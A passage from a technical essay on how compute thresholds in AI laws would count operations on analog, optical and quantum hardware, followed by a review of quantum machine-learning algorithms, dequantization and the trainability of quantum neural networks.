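In a digital spiking chip, a unit that receives a pulse adds the connection's weight to a stored total. The pulse is only a signal, but sending it to 1,000 units triggers 1,000 additions. These are usually integer additions, so California's wording covers them and the European wording probably doesn't. Because a pulse is either present or absent, no multiplication is needed, and each active connection requires one operation instead of the two in a MAC. If the chip stores the total as an electric charge, the argument is the same as for analog multiplication.

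A quantum gate is harder to classify. It changes the state of one or more qubits and takes no integer or floating-point number as input, except perhaps an angle in the control software. It hardly counts as an operation under the European and Californian texts. It would have counted as one "computational operation" under New York's original phrase, but a machine performing a billion gates per second would need about three billion years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶.

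Regulators could instead count the arithmetic that a digital computer would need to simulate the gate. Simulating a gate on one of 50 qubits by brute force means updating 2⁵⁰ complex numbers, one for each possible bit string. Each update takes two complex multiplications (six ordinary operations each) and one complex addition (two operations), for a total of 14. A single gate would count as 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and some 630 million gates would exceed the EU threshold even if the machine had learned nothing. Depending on the convention, the same gate counts as zero, one or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and none of these figures indicates what a model can do.

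| Text | Unit | Analog multiplication | Spike on a digital chip | Quantum gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | floating-point operations | doubtful | probably not | no |
| California; New York as amended | integer or floating-point operations | arguable | yes, as additions | no |
| New York's original text (replaced) | computational operations | yes | yes, as additions | probably, one each |
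| China's draft | operations, as translated | depends on the Chinese term | depends on the Chinese term | depends on the Chinese term |

### Two estimates of the same training run

The European Commission lets providers estimate a training run's compute either from the hardware (number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation) or from the model's architecture (for most language models, 6 × *N* × *D*). Either way, the estimate must be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

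On GPUs the two methods agree well enough for this. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4 across the 23 models that had both. At that difference, the geometric mean of the two is about 18% above the lower one. They recommend that regulators ask for both figures, because a large gap may be a sign of false reporting.

The architecture method still works when the hardware changes, because a provider who trained the same network on the same tokens would report the same total whether it used GPUs, analog arrays or optical processors.

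Besides a peak speed, the hardware method needs the utilisation, and the usual way of measuring this turns out to be important. Engineers take the number of tokens the machine processes per second, multiply it by the 6 × *N* operations that each token requires, and divide by the peak speed of all the chips together. If a provider puts this into the hardware formula, the peak speed cancels:

chips × peak × seconds × (6 × *N* × tokens per second) ÷ (chips × peak) = 6 × *N* × *D*

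When utilisation is measured this way, the hardware method gives the right answer on any machine, but only because it is then equivalent to the architecture method. It therefore no longer provides an independent check. If regulators instead assume a typical utilisation, as they can for GPUs, the estimate is independent but depends on the advertised peak, and nobody yet knows what utilisation is typical for a large optical or analog machine.

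The architecture method has limits too. The factor of six assumes a forward and a backward pass, but some researchers train physical devices without a backward pass. They change the weights slightly, run the network again and keep the changes that help. Two forward passes per token take 4 × *N* operations rather than 6 × *N*, but this kind of training may need far more passes to reach the same result, so regulators would have to know how many there were. The formula also assumes that each parameter takes part in about one MAC per token, which isn't true of an adjustable angle in a quantum circuit. Regulators also need the number of parameters and tokens, which developers often treat as trade secrets.

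Erben and colleagues take a third approach in discussing BitNet, a type of language model with 1-bit weights, for which a chip mostly adds and rarely multiplies. They recommend counting the operations that the chip actually performs, but their calculation measures energy instead. An ordinary 16-bit multiplication and addition take 7.66 picojoules, and the BitNet equivalent takes 0.20, or about 38 times less, so they divide the factor of six by 38.3 and arrive at 0.16 × *N* × *D*. If regulators applied this method to analog hardware, a chip that used a hundredth of the energy per MAC would be counted as performing a hundredth of the operations. The more efficient the machine, the less of its computation would be counted. The Commission's instruction to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, avoids this problem.

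### A trillion parameters on hybrid hardware

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The total calculated from the architecture is 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above California's threshold and 12 times the European one. If analog arrays perform 95% of these operations and the developer counts only the digital ones, the total falls to 6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds, although the model is the same.

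Both the share and the kind of work that moves to the analog arrays matter. Running the forward pass, propagating the error backward and calculating the weight updates each take about a third of the operations.

| Work done in analog | Digital operations left | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |
| forward pass | 8 × 10²⁵ | no | yes |
| forward pass and carrying back the error | 4 × 10²⁵ | no | yes |
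| 95% of everything | 6 × 10²⁴ | no | no |

Analog hardware that can only do the forward pass would bring this model below the American threshold. To get below the European one, the developer would have to move about 92% of the operations, including most of the weight corrections, so almost all of the training would have to be analog. Even then, a count of 6 × 10²⁴ is well above the 10²³ that marks a general-purpose model, so the EU's basic duties would still apply. The model's one trillion parameters are half the limit in China's draft, and it would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten or if officials counted the analog operations.

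The two estimates differ by a factor of 20, which a regulator would notice by asking for both but might miss by relying on records of GPU use. At 40% utilisation, the digital part of the run would occupy about 1,900 H100s for three months, whereas the whole run would need about 38,000.

The example assumes ordinary pre-training. Some newer training methods would make a low count easier to reach because they consist mostly of inference. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned by playing against itself. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search possible continuations before choosing a move, and about 10¹¹ to train on that move. Search therefore made up 99.8% of the total, and a chip that could run the network but not train it could have done all of the search.

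Developers of reasoning models use a related loop, in which the model attempts problems and then trains on the results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, most of it to improve reasoning. If that share keeps growing, running the attempts on analog inference chips could keep much of a model's compute out of a digital-only count long before anyone builds an analog machine that trains well.

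### When each operation becomes ten times cheaper

Even if regulators count every operation correctly on any hardware, a new type of machine that makes each operation ten times cheaper could change what the threshold means. This is the proxy gap, and we can judge its size by comparing the tenfold gain with ordinary progress. Erben and colleagues use a 2023 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 7.7 years. The estimate is three years old and the pace may have changed. At 1.25 times a year, a tenfold gain would take just over ten years, and at 1.5 times a year, just under six.

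A sudden tenfold gain would therefore be a large shock by the chip industry's standards, but a smaller one by those of AI developers. The compute used in their largest training runs grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024, mostly because they bought more chips. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about a year and a half.

Cheaper operations would also lead more developers to cross the threshold, rather than help them stay below it. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate by Sastry and colleagues that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million. If operations were ten times cheaper, the same run would cost about $700,000. University laboratories and small firms would start to cross a threshold that lawmakers meant for the richest companies, and the rule would cover too many models. Regulators could raise the threshold, but if they did so only to reduce their workload,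 they would stop examining models as capable as those they examined before.

A threshold in dollars would have the opposite problem, because it would exempt larger models as operations became cheaper. New York's original text required more than $100 million in compute as well as 10²⁶ operations. At $7 million per 10²⁵ operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the two conditions were close. If operations became ten times cheaper, a developer could perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ of them before reaching the cost limit, and models with more than ten times the operations threshold would be exempt. The amendment removed this weakness along with the broader wording.

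Better algorithms can bring a capable model below a fixed threshold by reducing the number of operations needed to train it. New hardware has this effect only if it solves the same problem with a different calculation that takes fewer operations, as some quantum algorithms may do. Analog and optical chips mostly perform the same multiplications as a GPU at a lower cost. If regulators count those multiplications, switching to such chips doesn't bring a model below the threshold.

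### Thresholds as a first filter

People criticized compute thresholds well before anyone worried about analog chips. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and ability is becoming less predictable, since small models often outperform larger ones. In her view, the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations have no clear scientific basis, the rules don't explain how to handle complications such as low-precision numbers, and a fixed threshold soon becomes obsolete.

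Erben and colleagues accept much of this but answer that a threshold only has to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for officials to examine properly, not measure danger. They would raise the European figure to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year. They note that the AI Act requires updates as technology changes, and that its Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold on the basis of its capabilities or impact. Slaughter and May report that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable measure for now.

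Their answer on technical complications is the most vulnerable to new hardware. They argue that the hardware estimate stays consistent whatever the model's architecture or precision, but this is true only while developers train on chips with a known peak speed.

Post-training is a problem for the filter even on GPUs. Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI used comparisons between good and bad answers to improve a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. This stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original training, and raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. That overall gain was small, but such methods can improve particular skills much more while using too little computation to reach any plausible threshold. Erben and colleagues also do not count extra computation that improves a model's answers during use towards the thresholds,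 because it happens after the model's release. Cheap inference hardware would let more users afford longer computation, so it could worsen this weakness even if every training operation were recorded.

Defending a threshold as only a first filter works well for errors near the threshold. If better algorithms let a developer match last year's leading model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the filter misses a model that is behind the frontier and similar to others officials have already seen. But a count that includes only digital operations could miss the largest model in the world, which is the kind the filter is meant to find.

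Such a model would be hard to hide for long. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and a leading model with a reported total of 6 × 10²⁴ operations would stand out. In Europe, the Commission could then designate it under Article 51(1)(b), and in China's draft the ranking test would apply. In California, the definition of a frontier model depends on the operation count. If a developer persuaded a court that analog multiplications are not integer operations, a model with too few digital operations would not be a frontier model, however well it performed. The legislature could respond, since the law provides for annual updates to its definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). In the law's findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's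 *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature also acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

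## Quantum algorithms for the calculations behind machine learning

A quantum computer could cause a severe proxy gap if it trained large neural networks using a different calculation that takes far fewer steps than a GPU's. Researchers have proposed many quantum algorithms to speed up machine learning since 2008, but several of the most promising have lost most of their advantage.

### Amplitudes and measurement

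The state of *n* qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, which are numbers that can be negative or complex and whose squared magnitudes add up to 1. Forty qubits have about 10¹² amplitudes, so in theory they could hold every parameter of a trillion-parameter model.

Getting the numbers back out is difficult. The probability that a measurement returns a particular bit string is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, and the measurement destroys the rest of the state. If a qubit has amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8, a measurement gives 0 in 36% of cases and 1 in 64%, so finding the amplitudes requires preparing and measuring the state many times. Under a theorem known as Holevo's bound, 40 qubits can yield at most 40 ordinary bits.

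Quantum gates also act linearly. They can mix amplitudes in fixed proportions but cannot, for example, square each one. Neural networks depend on non-linear steps between their layers, so they don't translate directly into gates.

### Solving linear equations

Many statistical methods, such as fitting a line to data, require finding a vector *x* that satisfies *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is an *N* × *N* table of known numbers and *b* is a list of *N* known numbers. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd (2008) gave a quantum method for this problem in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations*. Much of quantum machine learning builds on this method, usually called HHL. It needs one procedure that prepares a quantum state whose amplitudes are the entries of *b*, and another that finds the non-zero entries in any row of *A*. It outputs a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the entries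 of *x*.

The algorithm uses the eigenvectors of *A*, the directions in which *A* only stretches or shrinks a vector. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue, and along such a direction, solving the equation just means dividing by it. The quantum computer does this for all directions at once:

1. Prepare *b* as a state of log₂ *N* qubits.
2. Let this state evolve under *A* for a superposition of many different times. Each eigenvector's share of *b* rotates at a rate set by its eigenvalue, and a Fourier transform turns these rates into numbers in a second group of qubits.
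3. Rotate one extra qubit so that its amplitude for 1 is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue.
4. Reverse step 2 to clear the second group.
5. Measure the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the remaining state is proportional to *x*. If it is 0, the attempt has failed.

Suppose *A* has eigenvalues 1 and ¼, and *b* consists of equal parts of the two eigenvectors. Dividing by the eigenvalues gives a solution with parts in the ratio 1 to 4. In step 3, the extra qubit's amplitudes for the outcome 1 can be ¼ and 1, so the attempt succeeds with probability ½ × (¼)² + ½ × 1², or about 53%.

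The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is the condition number κ, here 4. A large κ makes failures more common and also demands longer evolution in step 2. With *s* as the largest number of non-zero entries in any row and ε as the permitted error, the run time grows as:

log(*N*) × *s*² × κ² ÷ ε

Harrow and colleagues compare this with the conjugate gradient method, a standard classical solver, whose run time for a suitable matrix grows as *N* × *s* × √κ × log(1/ε). For a trillion equations with ten non-zero entries per row, a condition number of 100 and an error of 1%, the quantum algorithm needs about 4 × 10⁹ steps and the classical one about 5 × 10¹⁴. If the condition number is a million, the classical method needs fewer steps, about 5 × 10¹⁶ compared with 4 × 10¹⁷. These estimates ignore constant factors.

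Later solvers are less sensitive to κ and ε. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015) replaced the factor 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε) in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence*. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists solvers whose running time grows only in proportion to κ, so the second example would again favour the quantum computer. These gains apply to preparing the state, but estimating a quantity from it by repeated measurement still takes about 1/ε² measurements.

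Harrow and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any quantum computation as a system of linear equations. A classical algorithm that was as fast as the quantum one on all such systems could therefore simulate every quantum computer efficiently, which most researchers think is impossible. So the exponential speedup is almost certainly real for some systems, but they may be very unlike the equations that arise in machine learning.

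### Loading the data and reading the answer

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, an essay subtitled "Read the Fine Print", sets out four conditions for HHL to be exponentially faster:

- The computer can load *b* quickly.
- It can carry out the evolution under *A* quickly, for instance because *A* has few non-zero entries and a suitable memory holds them.
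- The condition number is small.
- The user needs only limited information about *x*.

The last condition rules out many uses. In an example from *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) that satisfies it, every entry of *x* is either 1 or −1, and measurements can reveal what fraction of them are −1. A user who wants the entries themselves has to run the algorithm at least *N* times. In the first example above, a trillion runs of 4 × 10⁹ steps come to 4 × 10²¹ steps, nearly ten million times as many as the classical solver needs to return all of *x*.

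Loading the data is just as much of a problem. If *b* follows a simple formula, the quantum computer can compute the amplitudes itself. For arbitrary data, such as text or images, it has to read in each number, which already takes about *N* steps. The usual answer is quantum random-access memory, or quantum RAM, which accepts a superposition of addresses and returns the contents of all those cells in superposition. Someone still has to load the data into this memory, but a user who asks many questions about the same data can spread that work across them.

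Nobody has built a quantum RAM of useful size, and *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) calls the technology underdeveloped. Aaronson also raises an objection in principle, that the memory must be passive, without a separate processor for each stored number. Otherwise, those processors could together solve the equations classically in about log² *N* steps. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, add that keeping a quantum RAM free of errors takes so much classical control hardware that this hardware could often do the job directly. A quantum computer with that much control hardware might not be much easier to hide from regulators than a cluster of GPUs.

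### Classical sampling catches up

In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash proposed a quantum recommendation system. It works on a table with a row for each user and a column for each product, and assumes that a small number *k* of taste patterns explains most of the table. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) gives its run time as polynomial in *k* and proportional to the logarithm of the table's size, while the best classical methods then known took time polynomial in that size. The algorithm therefore appeared to offer an exponential speedup on a problem of commercial value.

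Their algorithm needs the table stored as a binary tree. The leaves hold the squares of the entries, and each node above holds the sum of the two below it, which lets a quantum computer prepare a row as a quantum state in a few steps. Ewin Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018) gave a classical computer similar access. An ordinary program starts at the top of such a tree and chooses each branch at random, with probability proportional to its sum. It soon reaches an entry, with probability proportional to the entry's square, just as in a quantum measurement.

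Such samples can be used to estimate the inner product of two lists. For *x* = (0.6, 0.8) and *y* = (0.8, 0.6), a program picks a position with probability equal to the square of *x*'s entry there, then records *y*'s entry divided by *x*'s. It gets 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33 with probability 0.36 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 with probability 0.64. The average is 0.96, the correct answer. The number of samples needed depends on the desired accuracy but not on the length of the lists. Tang combined estimates of this kind into a classical recommendation algorithm whose run time also avoids any polynomial dependence on the size of the table, which eliminated the quantum algorithm's exponential speedup.

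Researchers call this dequantization. Tang soon extended it to principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a dataset, and further papers covered linear equations with few underlying patterns and a general toolkit for quantum matrix calculations. *Dequantizing Short-Path Quantum Algorithms* (2026) extends the idea beyond linear algebra to a quantum method for optimisation. Tang's *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling* (2019) argues that if a quantum algorithm receives its data already prepared, a fair comparison should give the classical algorithm similar access to the data. The review *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) notes that a classical program would not have such access when the data are themselves quantum states, for instance from a physics experiment. Language models learn from ordinary text, so this exception hardly applies to them.

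Dequantization removes exponential speedups only where a few patterns nearly describe the whole matrix. In *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra*, Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) measured the speedup that remains in terms of ρ, the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the most it can stretch a unit vector. For an *N* × *N* matrix, ρ ranges from 1, when there is a single pattern, to √*N*, when the matrix stretches all directions equally. For well-conditioned linear systems at a fixed accuracy, a quantum algorithm needs about ρ queries to the data, while the best classical sampling algorithms need about ρ⁴. They prove that no classical algorithm with the same sampling access can do better in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor.

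For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with ρ = 100, this means roughly 100 quantum queries or 100 million classical ones. The matrix has 100 million entries, so the classical algorithm does little better than reading all of them. The proof uses matrices whose entries have known sizes but unknown signs. A classical query reveals at most one sign, while many of the probabilities in the answer depend on every sign.

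A fourth-power gap is large enough to matter. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite an estimate that such speedups are considerably more promising than quadratic ones on early error-corrected machines. But their count leaves out the work of building the data structures. To load an arbitrary matrix of this size, a computer must first handle 100 million entries, and the speedup only makes up for that work if the computer then reuses the matrix many times. Both algorithms also return just one random sample from the solution.

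### Grover's quadratic speedup

Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm needs no special structure in the problem. It finds one marked item among *N* in about √*N* checks, where a classical search needs *N*/2 on average. The computer starts by giving every item an equal amplitude of 1/√*N*. In each round it flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude and then reflects all amplitudes about their average, which at first raises the marked one by about 2/√*N*. After about 0.8 × √*N* rounds, or about 800,000 for a trillion items, a measurement almost certainly returns the marked item. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list in substantially fewer checks.

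Training a neural network differs from this kind of search because the backward pass computes which direction to move every parameter. A search that ignored this information would be hopeless even with a quadratic speedup. Grover's method could help with choices about the training setup, such as finding the best of 10,000 settings for the learning rate and the network's shape in about 80 checks. But each check would be a complete training run on the quantum computer, and the runs would have to happen one after another, whereas a GPU cluster can try many settings at the same time.

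A related technique estimates averages. To find the average slope of the error over a dataset to within ε, a classical computer needs about 1/ε² samples and a quantum computer needs about 1/ε, which is a quadratic speedup. For an ε of 1%, that is about 100 samples instead of 10,000. But developers already train successfully with rough averages over small batches, so greater accuracy would help them less than this comparison suggests. Kammerlander and colleagues leave quadratic speedups out of their compendium because such gains are unlikely to outweigh the overhead of early error-corrected quantum computers.

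### Training a pruned network

*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a quantum algorithm for training itself. The algorithm imitates gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters in many small steps. For *n* parameters and *T* steps, its run time grows as *T*² times a power of log *n*, or as *T* times such a power under stricter conditions. Ordinary gradient descent takes time proportional to *n* × *T*.

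The algorithm gets around the linearity of quantum gates with a method called Carleman linearization. Suppose a single parameter *u* follows the rule that its next value is 0.9*u* + 0.1*u*². If *u*² becomes a second variable *v*, the rule is linear: 0.9*u* + 0.1*v*. But the next value of *v* is 0.81*u*² + 0.18*u*³ + 0.01*u*⁴, so *u*³ and *u*⁴ must become variables too, and their rules require still higher powers, without end. The algorithm cuts off the list of variables at some point, writes all *T* steps as one huge system of linear equations and solves it with a version of HHL. It reads out the parameters only at the end.

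The result depends on several assumptions:

- The network must be sparse, with most of its connections removed.
- Training must be dissipative, meaning that small deviations mostly shrink from one step to the next. Otherwise the error from cutting off the list grows out of control.
- The learning rate must be small.
- The developer must have an explicit formula for each training step. Liu and colleagues concede that this may not hold for complicated networks.

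They tested these assumptions on ordinary computers, with image-recognition networks. They trained a network of 7 million parameters classically, pruned it to the largest 10% of its parameters, and tracked an estimate of the error during further training. The estimate fell at first and then grew exponentially, so they proposed reading out the parameters and reloading them every 100 steps, which loses some accuracy. For a network of 103 million parameters, they checked only that dissipation dominated immediately after pruning.

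These tests support the assumption about dissipation for short stretches of training, but they leave the speedup in doubt. If 10% of a trillion-parameter model remains after pruning, each restart means loading and reading 100 billion numbers, and that work grows in proportion to the size of the model. The run time is logarithmic only if the number of remaining parameters grows much more slowly than the model does. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to dequantize their algorithm, since a fast classical method for all equations of this type could simulate any quantum computer. As with HHL, that argument concerns the hardest equations, and those of a real network may be easier.

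Even if the proposal worked completely, its effect on compute thresholds would be limited, because it starts from a dense network that the developer has already trained on classical hardware. The operations used in that training would still count toward the thresholds.

### Saving memory instead of time

Zhao and colleagues avoid quantum RAM by feeding data to the quantum computer one sample at a time. Suppose the data determine which of *N* amplitudes should have their signs flipped. Each sample shows whether one particular amplitude needs a flip. If it does, the computer rotates that amplitude by a small angle. The sample is then discarded. With 1,000 amplitudes and 100,000 random samples, each amplitude comes up about 100 times, so rotating it by a hundredth of a half-circle each time adds up to a full change of sign.

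With this technique, a quantum computer whose size grows only as a power of log *N* can solve certain linear equations, sort items into two classes and find the main pattern in a dataset. A classical machine given about as many samples from the same random stream cannot do these tasks in general if its memory grows more slowly than *N*, for instance as *N*^0.99. This holds even with unlimited computing time, and the proof relies on no unproven conjecture about complexity.

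In simulations with film reviews and data on gene activity in single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits performed tasks that required 10,000 to a million times as much classical memory, if one qubit is counted as equal to one stored number. Both datasets fit in a laptop's memory, so the saving has no practical value at this scale. The tasks are also much simpler than training a language model, since the classifier only separates two groups with a flat boundary.

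The quantum approach saves memory but does little to reduce the number of operations. Loading the data still takes about *N* steps, and Zhao and colleagues say that classical machines with enough memory have comparable run times and may be faster in practice. A developer with a data centre already has that much memory.

### New results found with AI

AI systems now prove theorems about quantum algorithms, some of which confirm quantum advantages and some of which limit them. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the main bound on the quartic gap, which confirmed a quantum advantage. In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that limits quantum advantages, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the result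 concerns yes-or-no questions about a huge number of random bits that an algorithm can look up one by one. If a quantum algorithm answers such a question with *T* look-ups, a classical algorithm can answer it for most inputs with a number of look-ups polynomial in *T*.

The theorem fits the experience with HHL that exponential speedups need special structure. It doesn't settle anything about machine learning, because real data are not random, and it doesn't affect code-breaking, the simulation of molecules or search problems.

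*Quantum Algorithms for OPI Variants Beyond Locality and Classical Decodability* (2026) began as an attempt to prove that classical algorithms can match every quantum algorithm built on a certain template for problems about polynomials. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for the proof, but the model's agents instead found quantum algorithms that they could not match classically. After several more weeks of work with newer models, the researchers had found matching classical algorithms for only some of them.

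Other AI systems have made known quantum methods more efficient. In Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), Claude improved on the best published circuits for problems in chemistry, optimisation, physics and number theory, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, reports improvements of a similar size for scientific applications. These improvements could make quantum computers useful sooner, but they don't address neural network training.

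### Dense transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, poorly match the conditions for a quantum speedup. Nearly all of their weights are non-zero, so methods for sparse matrices don't apply, and the computer would need a quantum RAM. Training changes the weights after every batch, so the computer would have to keep rewriting that memory. After training, the developer wants every weight rather than a summary of them.

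The need to read the training data and write out the trained model limits how much a quantum algorithm could speed up training. The model in the earlier example has 10¹² parameters and learns from 2 × 10¹³ tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Any algorithm that uses all the text and returns all the parameters needs at least 2.1 × 10¹³ steps for reading and writing alone. This rules out an exponential speedup for the run as a whole. It also narrowly rules out a full quadratic speedup, which would reduce the number of steps to its square root, 1.1 × 10¹³. The limit still leaves room to cut the number of steps by a factor of up to nearly six trillion, although a quantum machine performs each step much more slowly than a GPU.

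None of the results above rules out such a speedup or provides an algorithm for it. Liu and colleagues leave dense pre-training to classical computers and say their method would need quantum RAM for any dense training. The compendium by Kammerlander and colleagues has no entry for training neural networks. It lists linear equations among the problems for which researchers still have to find concrete cases of quantum advantage, and calls the restrictions on them "very limiting". Trainable quantum circuits, which replace the neural network instead of speeding up its training, would avoid some of these obstacles but have other problems.

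## Quantum neural networks and how they perform

A quantum neural network is a circuit of quantum gates with adjustable settings. A classical computer changes the settings step by step until the circuit's measurements fit the training data. Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024), in *Better than classical?*, call the name somewhat misleading, since these are just circuits that take in data and can be trained with gradient descent. The gates can encode small inputs directly, without quantum RAM.

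### Training a circuit

One qubit is enough to show the procedure:

1. The qubit starts as 0, and a gate rotates it by an angle that represents the input, say 20°.
2. Another gate rotates it by an adjustable angle θ, currently 40°.
3. The computer measures the qubit and records +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. Over many runs, the average approaches cos(20° + θ), here 0.5.
4. To find out how the average depends on θ, the computer repeats the runs with θ raised by 90° and then with θ lowered by 90°, and halves the difference between the two averages.
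5. A classical program uses this slope to adjust θ, and the cycle starts again.

Step 4 is the parameter-shift rule. The two averages are about −0.87 and 0.87, and half their difference, about −0.87, is exactly the slope of the cosine at 60°. If the correct output for this input is +1, the program lowers θ. Larger models have many qubits, gates that entangle them, and one adjustable angle for each trainable gate.

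The rule is exact, but it handles one angle at a time. A circuit with a million angles needs two million settings for one gradient. With 1,000 runs per setting and a microsecond per run, that takes about 33 minutes for a single training example. For a trillion angles, it would take 63 years. Every run also includes all the gates, so the total number of gate operations grows with the square of the number of angles. The backward pass of an ordinary neural network takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

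The backward pass, or backpropagation, takes little compute because it reuses intermediate results stored during the forward pass. A quantum computer can't do the same, because measuring an intermediate state destroys it. *On quantum backpropagation, information reuse, and cheating measurement collapse* (2023) proves that quantum models cannot match the scaling of backpropagation without access to several copies of a state. With such copies, an algorithm can match that scaling in quantum resources, but how much classical computation it also needs depends on unsolved problems. Some researchers instead shift all angles at random at once, which needs only two settings per step. The one- and two-qubit models in *Entanglement as Memory* (2026) learned this way, but the gradient estimate gets noisier as the number of angles grows.

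### Barren plateaus

In many circuits, the slopes almost vanish as the number of qubits grows. Researchers call this a barren plateau because the training landscape is nearly flat in every direction. *Operator Learning with Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes the usual sign of a barren plateau, which is that the variance of the gradient shrinks as 2^(−*cn*) for *n* qubits and some constant *c*. If *c* = 1, a typical slope has a size of about 2^(−*n*/2). Random measurement error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so it takes about 2ⁿ runs to tell such a slope from zero.

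| Qubits | Typical slope | Runs needed per slope | Time at one microsecond per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 0.00003 | 10⁹ | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A small experiment can therefore succeed without showing that a larger one would. *Operator Learning with Variational Quantum Circuits* reports smooth training with up to 15 qubits, in shallow circuits that initially left their input almost unchanged, but warns that this doesn't guarantee smooth training at larger scales. Checking that the measured output still varies is not enough either, because the gradient can vanish even when the output varies normally. *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026) describes circuits where this happens because the effect of a parameter is lost partway through the circuit.

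### Does easy training make the quantum computer unnecessary?

Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit, for instance to a few layers of gates or to gates that respect some symmetry. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* that these restrictions usually let a classical computer do the same computation.

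The circuit's average output measures the overlap between the starting state and the final measurement traced backwards through the gates. Describing either one in full takes 4ⁿ numbers for n qubits. Two unrelated objects in a space that large hardly overlap, whatever the gates' angles, so the landscape is flat. A restricted circuit can keep the traced-back measurement inside a much smaller space, where the overlap is large enough to measure. But a classical computer simulating the circuit then only has to keep track of that smaller space.

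In a row of 1,000 qubits with ten layers of gates between neighbours, at most 20 qubits can influence the measurement of any one qubit. The gates outside this group cancel out, so a classical program needs about a million amplitudes (2²⁰) instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If the starting state is too complicated to calculate, a quantum computer can measure the relevant part of it once, and training then continues on classical hardware. Cerezo and colleagues examined eleven families of circuits with no barren plateaus and found a way to simulate each of them, though some of the simulations work only for most settings of the gate angles.

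This case-by-case survey does not prove the claim for every possible circuit, and Cerezo and colleagues list several possible exceptions. They constructed a circuit based on cryptography that has no plateau and that a classical computer cannot simulate, though they call it contrived. A well-chosen starting point might lead training through a region that nobody knows how to simulate. Quantum Boltzmann machines, which train on a different kind of score, fall outside the argument. A simulation that is efficient in theory may still be too slow in practice, which would leave room for a modest quantum speedup.

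In *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models* (2024), Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues replied that simulating a circuit is different from matching what it learns. They proved that some circuits with layers of trainable gates can learn tasks that no efficient classical method can, but left open whether any such task is useful. *Myths around quantum computation before full fault tolerance* (2025) points out that a developer might train a circuit classically and still need a quantum computer to draw samples from it.

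Work from 2026 hasn't changed these conclusions much. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) concludes that a circuit without a plateau isn't necessarily easy to simulate, but classical computers can simulate all of the paper's plateau-free examples. The review *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026) considers the known exceptions too artificial to be of practical use in machine learning.

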